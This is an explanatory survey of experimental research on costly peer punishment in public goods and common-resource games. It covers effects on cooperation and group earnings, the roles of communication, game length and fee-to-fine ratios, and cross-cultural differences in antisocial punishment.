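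Punished players who had contributed less than their full 20 tokens usually gave more in the next round. In fixed groups, they did so in 89% of 125 cases, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, they did so in 78% of 368 cases, with an average increase of 3.8 tokens. Some of these increases may not be responses to punishment, because someone who gives unusually little in one round will often give more in the next anyway. But without punishment, contributions generally fell from round to round, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain increases this frequent.

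Even the most persistent free-riders gave much more when they could be punished. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 20% of players in the fixed groups and 53% in the changing groups gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. With punishment, these same players gave 10 to 12 tokens more per round.

### Punishing people one will never meet again

A punisher in a changing group might still meet the same person later. Fehr and Gächter ran some sessions in which no two players ever met twice, and neither contributions nor punishment differed significantly there. They used the same safeguard in a further experiment, published in 2002, so players had no reason to punish to build a reputation, as the social theorist Jon Elster (2005) notes. Players still contributed large amounts, and contributions rose over the rounds.

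This work popularized the term "altruistic punishment", which means punishing someone at a cost to oneself and for no material gain. When a punished free-rider gives more in the next round, the benefit goes to a new group that does not include the punisher.

The word "altruistic" describes the result better than the motive. Fehr and Gächter observe in the 2000 paper that a person who only wanted others to be better off would never pay to make one of them poorer. Punishers might conceivably accept that harm for the sake of the free-rider's next partners. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested this idea by hiding all punishment from players until the end of the session, so that punishing could not improve anyone's later behaviour. Players still paid to punish, and they cooperated as much as players who saw their punishment after every round. This result also counts against the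 idea that people punish because they mistake a single meeting for a long relationship in which punishing would benefit them. It suggests, too, that the expectation of punishment can keep contributions up even when players have no evidence that anyone is punishing.

Punishment can raise contributions even if not everyone is willing to punish. Many participants in these experiments are consistently selfish, but Elster stresses that the structure of a game can lead selfish people to behave like altruists, or altruists to behave like selfish people. The same students in Zurich behaved both ways, depending on whether they could punish each other. When they couldn't, people who were willing to cooperate could protect themselves from free-riders only by giving less, so they ended up acting like free-riders. The threat of punishment gave those who would otherwise have given nothing a reason to contribute.

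### Larger experiments since then

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated a 2006 experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. Before each of 30 rounds, members of a group of twelve chose between rules that allowed sanctions and rules that did not. Those who chose sanctions could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player or to give another player 1. In the final round, average contributions with sanctions allowed ranged from 10.7 tokens out of 20 in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich. Without sanctions, they were between 1.3 and 3.4 tokens in every laboratory.

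That gap probably overstates the effect of punishment. Players chose their own rules, so those who wanted to cooperate may have gathered where sanctions were available, and they could reward each other as well as punish. The experiment supports a link between high contributions and peer sanctions in many places, but it is weaker evidence that punishment alone causes the whole gap.

Alsobay and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning their 7,100 online participants to games at random. They ran the games in identical pairs, except that players could punish in only one game in each pair. This also removes the worry about what the Zurich students could see. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. The researchers ran a second set of games to check the first, and there punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82%.

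These increases are much smaller than those in Zurich, partly because contributions were already high and had less room to rise. But punishment also closed less of the gap between baseline and full contribution, about a quarter to a third of it, compared with about half in Zurich's changing groups and three-quarters in its fixed groups. The online games had from 2 to 20 players and lasted from 1 to 30 rounds, and some let players chat or reward each other. Fehr and Gächter had studied silent groups with a low return on each token, conditions in which cooperation reliably collapses and punishment can raise contributions the most. Across the wider range of games, punishment still raised contributions, but on average the groups earned less after paying for it.

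## When does punishment leave the group better off?

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because the punisher's fee and the punished member's fine both come out of the group's earnings. Most of the evidence in favour of punishment concerns cooperation, not earnings. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 estimates from 76 papers and found that punishment raised cooperation by an average of 0.70 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average participant who faced punishment would cooperate more than about 76% of those who did not. Rewards had an effect of 0.51, but the difference could be due to chance. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) compared nine features of the games across six decades of experiments with nearly 230,000 participants. Communication and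 sanctions, which included both rewards and punishments, raised cooperation the most.

Neither result shows whether the participants earned more. Balliet and colleagues warn in a footnote that an incentive can raise cooperation and still be a very inefficient way to solve the dilemma.

### What a fine has to earn back

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, ran a game in which the break-even point for punishment is easy to calculate. Students at Indiana University played in fixed groups of four and received six tokens a round. A token was worth 10 cents to a player who kept it, or 5 cents to each of the four members if the player contributed it, so each contribution made the group 10 cents richer. After ten rounds, players in nine of the groups received six extra tokens a round. They could keep each extra token for 10 cents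 or spend it to take 10 cents from another member. Each token spent on punishment cost the group 20 cents, so it had to lead to two extra contributions for the group to break even.

Sefton and colleagues estimate that each token of punishment led its target to contribute about a tenth of a token more in the next round, which was worth 1 cent to the group. That gain is too small to cover the cost of the punishment, so punishing can leave the group better off only if the threat of it also keeps other people contributing, or if its effect lasts for many rounds.

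Contributions in groups that could punish stayed above half of the available tokens, while those in groups without punishment kept falling, though the difference over the ten rounds was not statistically significant. Earnings dropped when punishment began, then recovered as players cut their spending on it from 31% of their extra tokens to 16%, but did not catch up with earnings in the groups that could not punish. Two of the nine groups punished much more than the others, and their eight members were among the nine lowest earners. A few groups that punish heavily can therefore cause an average loss even when the rest do reasonably well.

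### Punishment with and without talk

In Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's resource game, punishment left groups better off if they had talked and worse off if they had not. Players with 25 tokens each first played ten rounds without punishment. After that, they could pay a fee at the end of each round to fine another player. They could see how many tokens each of the others had put into the resource, but the list used computer numbers to hide identities. Players learned how much others had fined them but not who had done it.

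Ostrom reports the yields below. The last column shows the fees and fines converted into cents, where a yield of 100% is 324 cents a round for the group.

| Arrangement | Net yield | Net yield after fees and fines | Fees and fines per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no punishment | 21% | 21% | none |
| Punishment only | 37% | 9% | 91 cents |
| One discussion, punishment imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% | 58 cents |
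| Discussion, then a vote in favour of punishment | 93% | 90% | 10 cents |

Silent groups used the resource more sensibly when they could punish, which added about 52 cents a round to their gain, but they spent 91 cents to achieve this. Players punished more when the fee was lower. They mostly fined the people who had put the most into the resource, but they also fined people they suspected of having fined them. Ostrom concluded that they were overusing punishment and probably got some personal satisfaction from it.

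Groups that talked once and then had punishment imposed on them kept 67% of the possible gain, compared with 55% for groups that talked once and could not punish. Groups that met before every round, without punishment, did slightly better, at 73%. If a group can keep meeting, imposed fines may not be worth their cost.

The groups that voted for punishment did best. Their members broke agreements only 4% of the time, so they had little reason to fine anyone and lost only 3 points of yield to fees and fines. However, the 90% figure covers only the groups that adopted punishment. Groups in which most people want enforcement may be easier to hold to an agreement even without a vote, so the vote may not explain all of their success.

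In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom tested the same combinations in a more realistic setting, a computer game that 165 people played in 33 groups of five. Each player moved a figure around a grid of 29 by 29 cells and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew only next to existing ones, so an empty grid stayed empty. A group that grabbed everything at once collected little more than the 210 tokens it started with, while one that kept the grid about half full and harvested what was left just before the four minutes ran out could collect about 665.

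Every group played six of these four-minute periods. In three of them, players could talk, punish or do both, and in the other three they could do neither. They talked by text chat before the period began. Players could punish at any moment by giving up one of their own tokens to take two from someone else.

Groups that started without communication or punishment stripped the grid of tokens within about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third attempts. Communication raised the harvest by about 92 tokens a period, and by about 17 more with each period of practice. A common plan was for everyone to wait a set time while the tokens grew back. Punishment alone added about 4 tokens, which was not significantly different from zero, and adding punishment to communication made no significant difference either.

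Among players who could not talk in the token game, punishment failed because it did not change how they harvested. Its cost does not explain the failure, since these harvest figures do not subtract fees and fines. The players punished each other about three times a period, which would have cost the group only about 9 tokens. In Ostrom's silent groups, punishment did improve use of the resource, but the groups paid too much for it in fees and fines.

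Janssen and colleagues explain this by arguing that players who were fined without any chat could not be sure why. A player who lost two tokens might have taken too many, moved too fast, or harvested in the wrong place or pattern. Players who could chat slowed down after being punished, while those who could not chat behaved no differently from unpunished players. Fines are easier to interpret in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, where players choose only how much to contribute and contributing more always helps the group.

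The benefit of talk also lasted longer. Groups that had talked in the first three periods collected about 121 tokens more per period in the last three, when they could no longer talk. Groups that had been able to punish collected about 32 fewer. Among the groups that had started with both talk and punishment, the later decline appeared only in those that had actually punished. Punishment may have damaged their agreements, as the researchers suggest, but those agreements may already have been failing.

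Players who could not talk had another reason to avoid punishing. In a survey afterwards, they said they had feared retaliation, which players who could talk did not mention. Punished players retaliated fairly rarely, 13% of the time when players could not talk and 9% when they could.

Cason and Gangadharan had an equally negative result in their public goods game with a changing return. Punishment increased neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not the players could make agreements, and players who could talk did not need it. A changing return may make fines harder to interpret, because the best contribution for the group can lie somewhere in the middle of the range. But punishment can still raise cooperation in games with a changing return. Kingsley (2015), in *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments*, repeated an earlier experiment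 from Cason and Gangadharan's *Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment* (2015). He gave the public goods game and the common pool resource game the same payoffs and found that punishment raised cooperation by about the same amount in each.

Punishment may help more when talk alone leaves a group divided. In *Covenants before the swords*, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair studied groups whose members benefited unequally from cooperation, so the most profitable plan was not the most equal one. They report that combining talk and punishment significantly increased both cooperation and earnings. This fits the results from Ostrom's 25-token groups, which missed much of the possible gain after one discussion and recovered some of it with punishment.

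### How long the group stays together

Punishment lowers the group's earnings now but can raise contributions later, so it should benefit the group more when more rounds remain. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in a 2008 experiment with 207 people in fixed groups of three. Groups played either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment, and everyone knew the number of rounds in advance.

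*The benefits of punishment* (2008), a release from the University of Nottingham, describes a game in which each player had 20 tokens. Each token contributed returned half a token to each of the three group members, for a net group gain of half a token. For each token a player spent on punishment, the punished player lost three.

Suppose one member contributes nothing. He keeps 20 tokens that would have returned him only 10 if he had contributed them, so the others have to fine him about 10 tokens to cancel his advantage. The fine costs them a little over 3 tokens in fees, so the group loses about 13 in total. If he then contributes everything, the group gains 10 tokens a round and is ahead by the second round. Ten rounds should therefore be more than enough for punishment to leave the group better off, provided that players respond to it and the punishing stops.

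Groups needed more than ten rounds to benefit from punishment. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that players in a ten-round game contributed 3.6 tokens more when they could punish, but earned 4.7 tokens less per round. In a fifty-round game, they contributed 9.6 tokens more and earned about 3 tokens more. Each extra token contributed added half a token to the group's earnings, so we can estimate the cost of punishment by subtracting the actual change in earnings from the gain the extra contributions should have produced.

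| | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contribution per player per round | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Gain from the extra contributions | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Change in earnings after fees and fines | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Implied cost of punishment | 6.5 | about 1.8 |

If these are all averages over the whole game, players in the longer game gained more from cooperation and spent far less on punishment. They had more time to recover early losses, but that is only part of the reason. Even in their first ten rounds, players who expected fifty contributed more and punished less heavily than those who knew they would stop at ten. They had no more experience at that point, so they must have been responding to the longer game they expected. With forty rounds ahead, a free-rider has more to lose from a quarrel, and a contributor has more to gain by correcting him early. According to the Nottingham release,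 the mere possibility of sanctions was enough to keep most people contributing in the long game.

This also explains why earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when some players free-rode and others punished without having to worry about the consequences. Sefton observed that people punished free-riders even in the final round, which he attributed to emotion.

A later experiment, reported in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, found the same pattern of early losses and later gains over 40 rounds. Groups that could punish earned less at first than groups that could only express disapproval, and probably less than groups that could do neither. Earnings then rose steadily in the groups that could punish, but showed no steady trend in the groups that could do neither.

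Even with more time, punishment does not always raise a group's earnings. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* describes a game in which a group could preserve a resource for the groups that came after it. Punishment helped sustain the resource for more generations, but the fees and fines cancelled the gain, and average earnings among the 420 participants did not differ significantly between games with and without punishment.

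The fifty-round experiment also limited the harm from punishment in ways that everyday life may not. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that its players could not take revenge on whoever had punished them. Players also received 20 new tokens each round, so a fine never reduced what they could contribute in the next round. By contrast, a farmer who loses his pump in a dispute over water may have less to offer his neighbours for the rest of the season.

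### The price of a fine

The fee-to-fine ratio is the amount a punisher pays compared with the amount the target loses. It was 1 to 1 in Sefton, Shupp and Walker's game and 1 to 3 in the fifty-round game. Deterrence costs less when each token spent on punishment takes more from the target. At a ratio of 1 to 1, players would have to spend 10 tokens to impose the 10-token fine in the example above, and the group would lose 20 tokens in total instead of about 13.

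Players do not always aim for a particular fine. If they spend the same amount on punishment whatever the ratio of fine to fee, a higher ratio destroys more of the group's money. Whether the group still benefits depends on how quickly the threat makes actual punishment unnecessary. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that more severe punishment increased both contributions and earnings after punishment costs in long public goods games where players could observe each other's contributions accurately.

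Making punishment free would save the fees that punishers pay, but it might also weaken punishment's effect. Balliet and colleagues found that incentives had a stronger effect on cooperation when they were costly to administer than when they were free. They had predicted this, reasoning that people take a sanction more seriously when the person imposing it gives something up, because the sacrifice suggests that the punisher cares about the group.

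### Varying fourteen features at once

All these experiments changed one or two features of a game and held the rest fixed, so they cannot tell us which features matter most. Alsobay and colleagues designed their much larger experiment to answer that question, and published the results in *Science* as *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026). Apart from punishment itself, they varied:

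- the number of players and rounds, and whether players knew how many rounds remained;
- the return on each contribution, whether players had to contribute all or nothing, and whether their money started in private hands or in the common fund;
- whether players could chat, see each other's earnings, and learn who had punished or rewarded them;
- whether players could reward each other, and the cost and size of punishments and rewards.

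The participants, recruited through two online platforms, made 147,618 decisions. In a first wave, the researchers ran 320 versions of the game, normally once each, to cover as many combinations as possible. In a second wave, they chose 20 new combinations at random and ran each with and without punishment, 8 to 12 times per version. They could then look for patterns in the first wave and use the second to check whether those patterns held in new games.

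They measured what they call normalized efficiency, the public goods equivalent of net yield after fees and fines. It is 0% if nobody contributes and 100% if everyone contributes everything, provided that nobody punishes or rewards. Punishment reduced average efficiency from 71% to 63% in the first wave and from 72% to 68% in the second, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Contributions rose by 7 or 8 percentage points. In such a game, each extra point of contributions should add one point of efficiency, so fees and fines must have lowered efficiency by roughly 12 to 15 points.

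Results varied widely around the average. In the second wave, punishment cut efficiency from 72% to 40% in the worst combination of features and raised it from 63% to 81% in the best, a relative loss of 44% and a gain of 29%. In the first wave, where the researchers sorted the games into 20 clusters of similar designs, the largest relative loss was also 44% and the largest gain was 43%. These extremes probably overstate the true range, since the highest and lowest of 20 estimates are usually partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between designs account for a little over a third of the variation in their estimates, and sampling error for the rest. Their tests still indicate that the effect of punishment varied between designs.

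To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict efficiency with punishment from a game's features and the group's efficiency without punishment. They then tested the model on the second wave, shuffling the values of one feature at a time so that, for example, a silent game might be labeled as one with chat. The more a feature matters for prediction, the more shuffling it increases the model's errors.

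| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | How it affects the result of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Improves it consistently |
| Money starts in the common fund | 18% | Improves it if players can withdraw any amount, worsens it if they must withdraw all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds improve it only if players can chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Improves it consistently |
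| Size of the fine compared with the fee | About zero | No clear effect |

Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. Players who can talk may agree on what deserves punishment and who should carry it out, so that several players don't punish the same free-rider while another goes unpunished. This fits Ostrom's results well. However, the model may exaggerate how much chat improves punishment. Chat raises earnings whether or not players can punish, and in the first wave the model usually had only one game without punishment to estimate how well a group would do without it. One game gives a noisy estimate, so part of chat's general effect on earnings may have been counted as an improvement in punishment.

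In Sefton, Shupp and Walker's experiment, groups that could both reward and punish had the highest contributions and earnings. Players in these groups began by spending 42% of their extra tokens on rewards and 8% on punishment, while players who could only punish began by spending 31% on punishment. Being able to reward seems to have made players punish less at the start. When players could only reward, they had almost stopped doing so by the final round, and contributions collapsed.

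The result for the number of rounds is harder to reconcile with the fifty-round experiment, in which punishment left groups that could not talk better off. Alsobay and colleagues ran games of at most 30 rounds, which may have been too short for silent groups to recover their losses. Their groups also had less to gain from punishment, because they already contributed a lot without it. Letting players see each other's earnings weakened the benefit of longer games. Contributors may have become discouraged when they saw free-riders doing better, or feared that others could work out who had punished them, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

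It is also surprising that the fee-to-fine ratio had no effect, since both theory and Ambrus and Greiner's results gave reason to expect one. The researchers suggest that the setting matters more than the mechanics of the fine, but they allow that the model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave. The ratio could still matter within a particular game even if it doesn't help much in predicting results across hundreds of games.

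Forecasting the effect of punishment is difficult even for specialists. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the same outcomes as the model. The model explained 53% of the variation in efficiency across the new games, compared with 2% for the academics' average forecast and 5% for the public's. None of the 553 people did better than the model. The gap is large, but there were only 20 new games, and the model's statistical margin over the academics' average forecast was thin.

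The researchers recruited all participants from similar online pools, so their results show how punishment varies between games, not between societies. An earlier experiment found large differences between participants playing the same game in 16 cities. National Geographic's *Winners don't punish* reports that groups in 13 of those cities earned less on average when they could punish.

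## Why are cooperators punished, and why more in some societies?

Players sometimes pay to punish the members who contribute most to their group. Researchers call punishment antisocial when its target contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare among the Western students who took part in most of the early experiments, but *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that it was common in many other places. That paper reports the 16-city experiment in which most groups earned less when they could punish.

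### The same game in 16 cities

The players were 1,120 undergraduates of similar age, mostly from middle-class families, who usually did not know each other. They played Fehr and Gächter's public goods game in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. Nobody learned who had punished them.

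The table lists average contributions in each city. The last column uses a count from Suleiman and Samid's (2021) reanalysis of the original data, *Punishment Strategies across Societies*.

| City | Contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Contribution with punishment | Players who punished people giving as much as they did or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 14% |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 21% |
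| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | 36% |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 34% |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | 32% |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 39% |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | 27% |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 30% |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 32% |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 49% |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 59% |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 57% |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 79% |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 50% |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | 60% |
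| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 66% |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though in some of these the evidence was statistically weak. In the other five it made no significant difference. Contributions varied far more between cities with punishment than without it, and a city's contributions without punishment were a poor predictor of its contributions with it. Melbourne's students gave the least when they could not punish and nearly three times as much when they could. Students in Dnipropetrovsk and Muscat were among the highest contributors without punishment and gave about the same amount with it.

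Earnings differed just as much. Based on Suleiman and Samid's figures, players in Boston earned about 28 tokens a round with punishment, while players in Muscat earned about 11. Players earn 20 tokens each if nobody in their group contributes or punishes, and average earnings were below that in six of the 16 cities. In Muscat, earnings fell from about 26 tokens without punishment to 11 with it. Contributions there were the same in both cases, so almost all of the fall came from fees and fines.

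### Who punished whom

Players punished free-riders, meaning people who gave less than they did, about as heavily in almost every city, and the differences between cities were only marginally significant. Antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied much more. It hardly occurred in some cities, while in others it was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions. When Herrmann and colleagues ranked the cities on both measures, the correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

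The definition of antisocial punishment also includes punishing someone who gave the same amount as the punisher. If two players both give nothing and one fines the other, the fine counts even though neither cooperated. Other researchers have counted only the punishment of people who gave more than the group's average, or of the group's top contributor.

Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, offer an account of why only antisocial punishment varied between cities. They used a statistical model to sort the same 1,120 students by how they punished. About 18% never punished, 52% punished only free-riders, and 30% punished free-riders and cooperators alike. Both kinds of punisher were about equally hard on free-riders, so a city with more indiscriminate punishers had more antisocial punishment but no less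 punishment of free-riders. In a 2019 version of the analysis, which did not separate out the students who never punished, indiscriminate punishers made up 44 to 59% of students in the Arabic-speaking and formerly communist cities, and 18 to 22% in the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian cities. Groups made up entirely of indiscriminate punishers earned 41% less than groups made up entirely of players who punished only free-riders.

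Antisocial punishment can weaken the effect of punishing free-riders. Someone who expects a fine whether she gives 5 tokens or 15 has little reason to give 15. Herrmann and colleagues found that low contributors gave significantly more after a fine in only 11 of the cities, and that the increase per fine was smaller where antisocial punishment was common. As another explanation, they suggest that students in some cities may have felt less ashamed when others punished them for giving little.

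However, antisocial punishment can't explain the whole gap. In the cities where players later spent the most on it, contributions were already lower in the first round, before anyone had been punished in that game. Students there may have expected other players to treat them badly, or a general distrust of strangers may have made them both less generous and readier to punish.

### Revenge for earlier fines

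A free-rider who is fined can guess that the fine came from someone who contributed more, since higher contributors are the most likely to punish. Fining high contributors in the next round is therefore a rough way to take revenge. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by checking whether players punished cooperators more after being punished themselves. They did across all cities, and the effect was clear in seven of the 16.

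Suleiman and Samid noticed that antisocial punishment was fairly rare in five of these seven cities, including Boston and Zurich. Among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, the effect was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. Sample size partly explains this, since Samara had 152 students and Athens only 44. Still, revenge seems to explain some individual acts of punishment better than it explains why Athens had so much more antisocial punishment than Zurich.

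In an experiment with 192 students in Haifa, Suleiman and Samid compared fixed groups with groups in which no two players ever met twice. Players in the changing groups could not take revenge on the person who had fined them, so if revenge were the main motive, antisocial punishment should have been much rarer there. Players spent about as much on it in both designs, and they did not punish cooperators significantly more after being fined in either one. These are weak tests, because the changing groups provided only five independent sessions and an angry player might punish a stranger instead. The timing of punishment is harder to reconcile with revenge. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers report in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that players in the 16-city experiment already punished cooperators in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge.

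Revenge can do more damage when players know who punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game, in which players saw who had punished them and could pay to punish those people back. Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, is an early report on students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Players in changing groups retaliated against 25% of the 136 punishments they received, usually with exactly as many points as they had been given and sometimes with more.

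In the three sessions with changing groups, players contributed an average of 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 tokens when they could punish and retaliate, compared with 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 when they could do neither. Nikiforakis reports an overall average of 3.77 with punishment and retaliation, but the three session averages imply about 5. Both figures are far below the average of 10.4 tokens in the single comparison session where players could punish but not retaliate. By the last round, contributions had fallen to 3.1 tokens in the groups that could retaliate, compared with 9.3 in the comparison session.

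Most of this damage came from the fear of revenge. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders who could hit back. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than with no punishment. The silent players in the token-harvesting game described earlier also said they had held back for fear of retaliation. Kamei and Tabero (2025) found that punishment has only modest effects when players can strike back, whether individuals or teams of three make the decisions.

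Communication can limit the harm. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Solaz and colleagues, 2016), players kept the same identifiers throughout, so they could follow each other's behaviour. The chance to strike back did not lower cooperation, which depended most on whether players could communicate. A player who can explain a fine or ask for a higher contribution gives the target less reason to treat the fine as an attack.

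### Getting ahead, fitting in and pushing others to give more

A player who wants to earn more than others has a reason to punish anyone, because spending one token to take three from someone improves her position relative to the target by two tokens. If she gives 5 tokens and another player gives 15, she is already 10 tokens ahead of him before the punishment stage. A dislike of inequality between the two of them can't explain why she would then fine him, but a desire for a bigger lead can.

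Bryson and colleagues think that the reward is status. In their computer simulations of evolving populations, antisocial punishment was never advantageous unless it brought some benefit outside the game's payoffs. They propose that people who punish gain status because others become wary of confronting them. The simulations support the idea that some hidden benefit is needed, but they don't show that it is status.

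Dislike of inequality could still matter indirectly, an idea Bruhin and colleagues credit to earlier theoretical work by Thöni. Suppose two players contribute equally and one spends three tokens on punishing a free-rider. She ends up three tokens behind the other contributor if he punishes nobody. If she expects this, she can narrow the gap by punishing the other contributor too. This would help to explain why so many people punish both free-riders and cooperators.

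Low contributors may also resent people who make them look bad, which psychologists call "do-gooder derogation". Or players may dislike anyone who gives less or more than is normal in the group. Suleiman and Samid favour this second explanation and call people who punish both low and high contributors norm-keepers. By their count, norm-keepers made up 11% of players in Boston, 55% in Athens and 63% in Muscat. In their Haifa experiment, norm-keepers contributed about half of their tokens or a little less, which is more than one would expect if punishing cooperators were simply revenge by extreme free-riders.

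In most of the 16 cities, people punished cooperators less the more those cooperators gave. Resentment and conformity should both have the opposite effect, making people punish the most generous members hardest. Haifa's fixed groups were an exception, with fines growing as the target's contribution exceeded the punisher's by more. Its changing groups showed no such pattern.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) tested conformity more directly, using a two-person prisoner's dilemma and varying how many of the other players cooperated. If people punish whoever is unusual, cooperators should receive more punishment when cooperation is rare. Instead, there was more antisocial punishment when cooperation was common. Conformity may matter more in larger groups than in pairs, so the experiment doesn't rule it out as an explanation for the results in the 16 cities.

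The lighter punishment of very generous members fits better with an attempt to get more from people who could still give more. Bryson and colleagues found that the lowest contributor sometimes punished the second-lowest, apparently to make that person give more while the punisher kept free-riding. This motive is selfish, but the whole group gains if the punishment works. The motive can't explain why anyone would fine a player who already gives all 20 tokens.

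No single motive explains all of this evidence. A fine looks the same in the data whether it comes from anger, rivalry or strategy, and different players probably had different reasons. Revenge has the strongest support in games where players know who punished them, but it does not explain the differences between cities well.

### Do free-riders or contributors change more?

Suleiman and Samid argue that most of the gain from punishment in the 16 cities came from people who were already inclined to contribute. Researchers usually attribute the gain to deterrence, meaning that free-riders start to contribute because they fear a fine. Suleiman and Samid compared contributions with and without punishment for four kinds of player. Those who punished only free-riders, and those who punished nobody, increased their contributions much more than those who punished cooperators. For each of the first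 two groups, more than half of the increase came in the first round with punishment, before any player had punished anyone in that game.

The jump in the first round is good evidence that the prospect of punishment matters more than the fines themselves, as in Zurich. It is much weaker evidence against deterrence, because Suleiman and Samid sorted players by what they did once punishment was possible. Someone who gave nothing without punishment and 20 tokens with it, purely out of fear, could easily be sorted into the cooperative kinds. The sorting also depends partly on the contributions it is meant to explain, since a player who gives all 20 tokens can't punish anyone who gives more, nor can a player who gives nothing punish anyone who gives less. Fehr and Gächter avoided this problem by identifying persistent free-riders from the rounds without punishment, and those players gave much more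 when others could punish them.

Part of the gain could still come from contributors, because the threat of punishment gives conditional cooperators more reason to expect others to contribute. To separate this effect from fear of punishment, researchers would have to measure what each player expected from the others.

### Norms, courts and trust

Herrmann and colleagues looked for features of each country that might explain why its students punished cooperators. One was the strength of civic norms, measured by how strongly people condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Another was the rule of law, measured by an index of confidence in the police, courts and contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker civic norms and weaker rule of law, even when the analysis included both measures. Students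 also punished free-riders more harshly where civic norms were stronger, but the rule of law was not significantly related to this punishment.

This result runs against the idea that informal punishment substitutes for courts and police where those work badly. If the pattern is causal, people punish each other most usefully where official enforcement also works well. But it may not be causal. Richer countries tend to have a stronger rule of law, and Bryson and colleagues point out that a readiness to punish cooperators could itself weaken a country's institutions, or that a third factor could cause both.

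The comparison also includes only 16 samples of students, each from a different city, and only Switzerland is represented by more than one city. Its two cities, Zurich and St. Gallen, had very similar results. Athens, Dnipropetrovsk and Melbourne each had 11 groups of players or fewer, so a few quarrelsome groups could have noticeably changed a city's average. Using students made the cities easier to compare, but students are wealthier and better educated than most of their compatriots, so Muscat's 52 undergraduates are a poor basis for conclusions about Omanis in general.

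Cultural background still seems to matter beyond the make-up of particular groups. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010), in *Culture and cooperation*, sorted the 16 cities into six cultural areas and separated differences between cultures from those between individuals and between groups. Culture had a substantial influence of its own on how much people contributed, especially when they could punish.

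Trust is another possible explanation, and it could plausibly work in either direction. Punishment might be the only thing that persuades people to contribute when they distrust each other. But people who trust each other may accept a fine as a fair reminder of a shared rule rather than an insult. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) compared these predictions using 83 estimates from 33 papers, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. It measured trust by the share of people in each country who say that most people can be trusted.

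Punishment raised cooperation more in high-trust societies. Trust alone accounted for 11% of the variation in the effect of punishment, and the relationship held after controlling for national wealth, democracy and game design. Saudi Arabia was a clear exception, because reported trust was high but punishment did not raise cooperation there. Across all societies, punishment raised cooperation by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after correcting for possible publication bias.

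For ten of the 18 societies in Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis, including Greece, Turkey, China and Denmark, the only estimate comes from Herrmann and colleagues' 16-city experiment. The meta-analysis shows that trust fits the pattern in those data, but it adds little evidence that the pattern would appear again with new participants.

Later experiments differ on how much antisocial punishment varies between societies. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (2016), participants from India and the United States played a two-person game in which one player could steal from the other. Indian participants were about ten times as likely as American participants to punish a partner who had not stolen. But Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, found hardly any difference in antisocial punishment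 among students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey.

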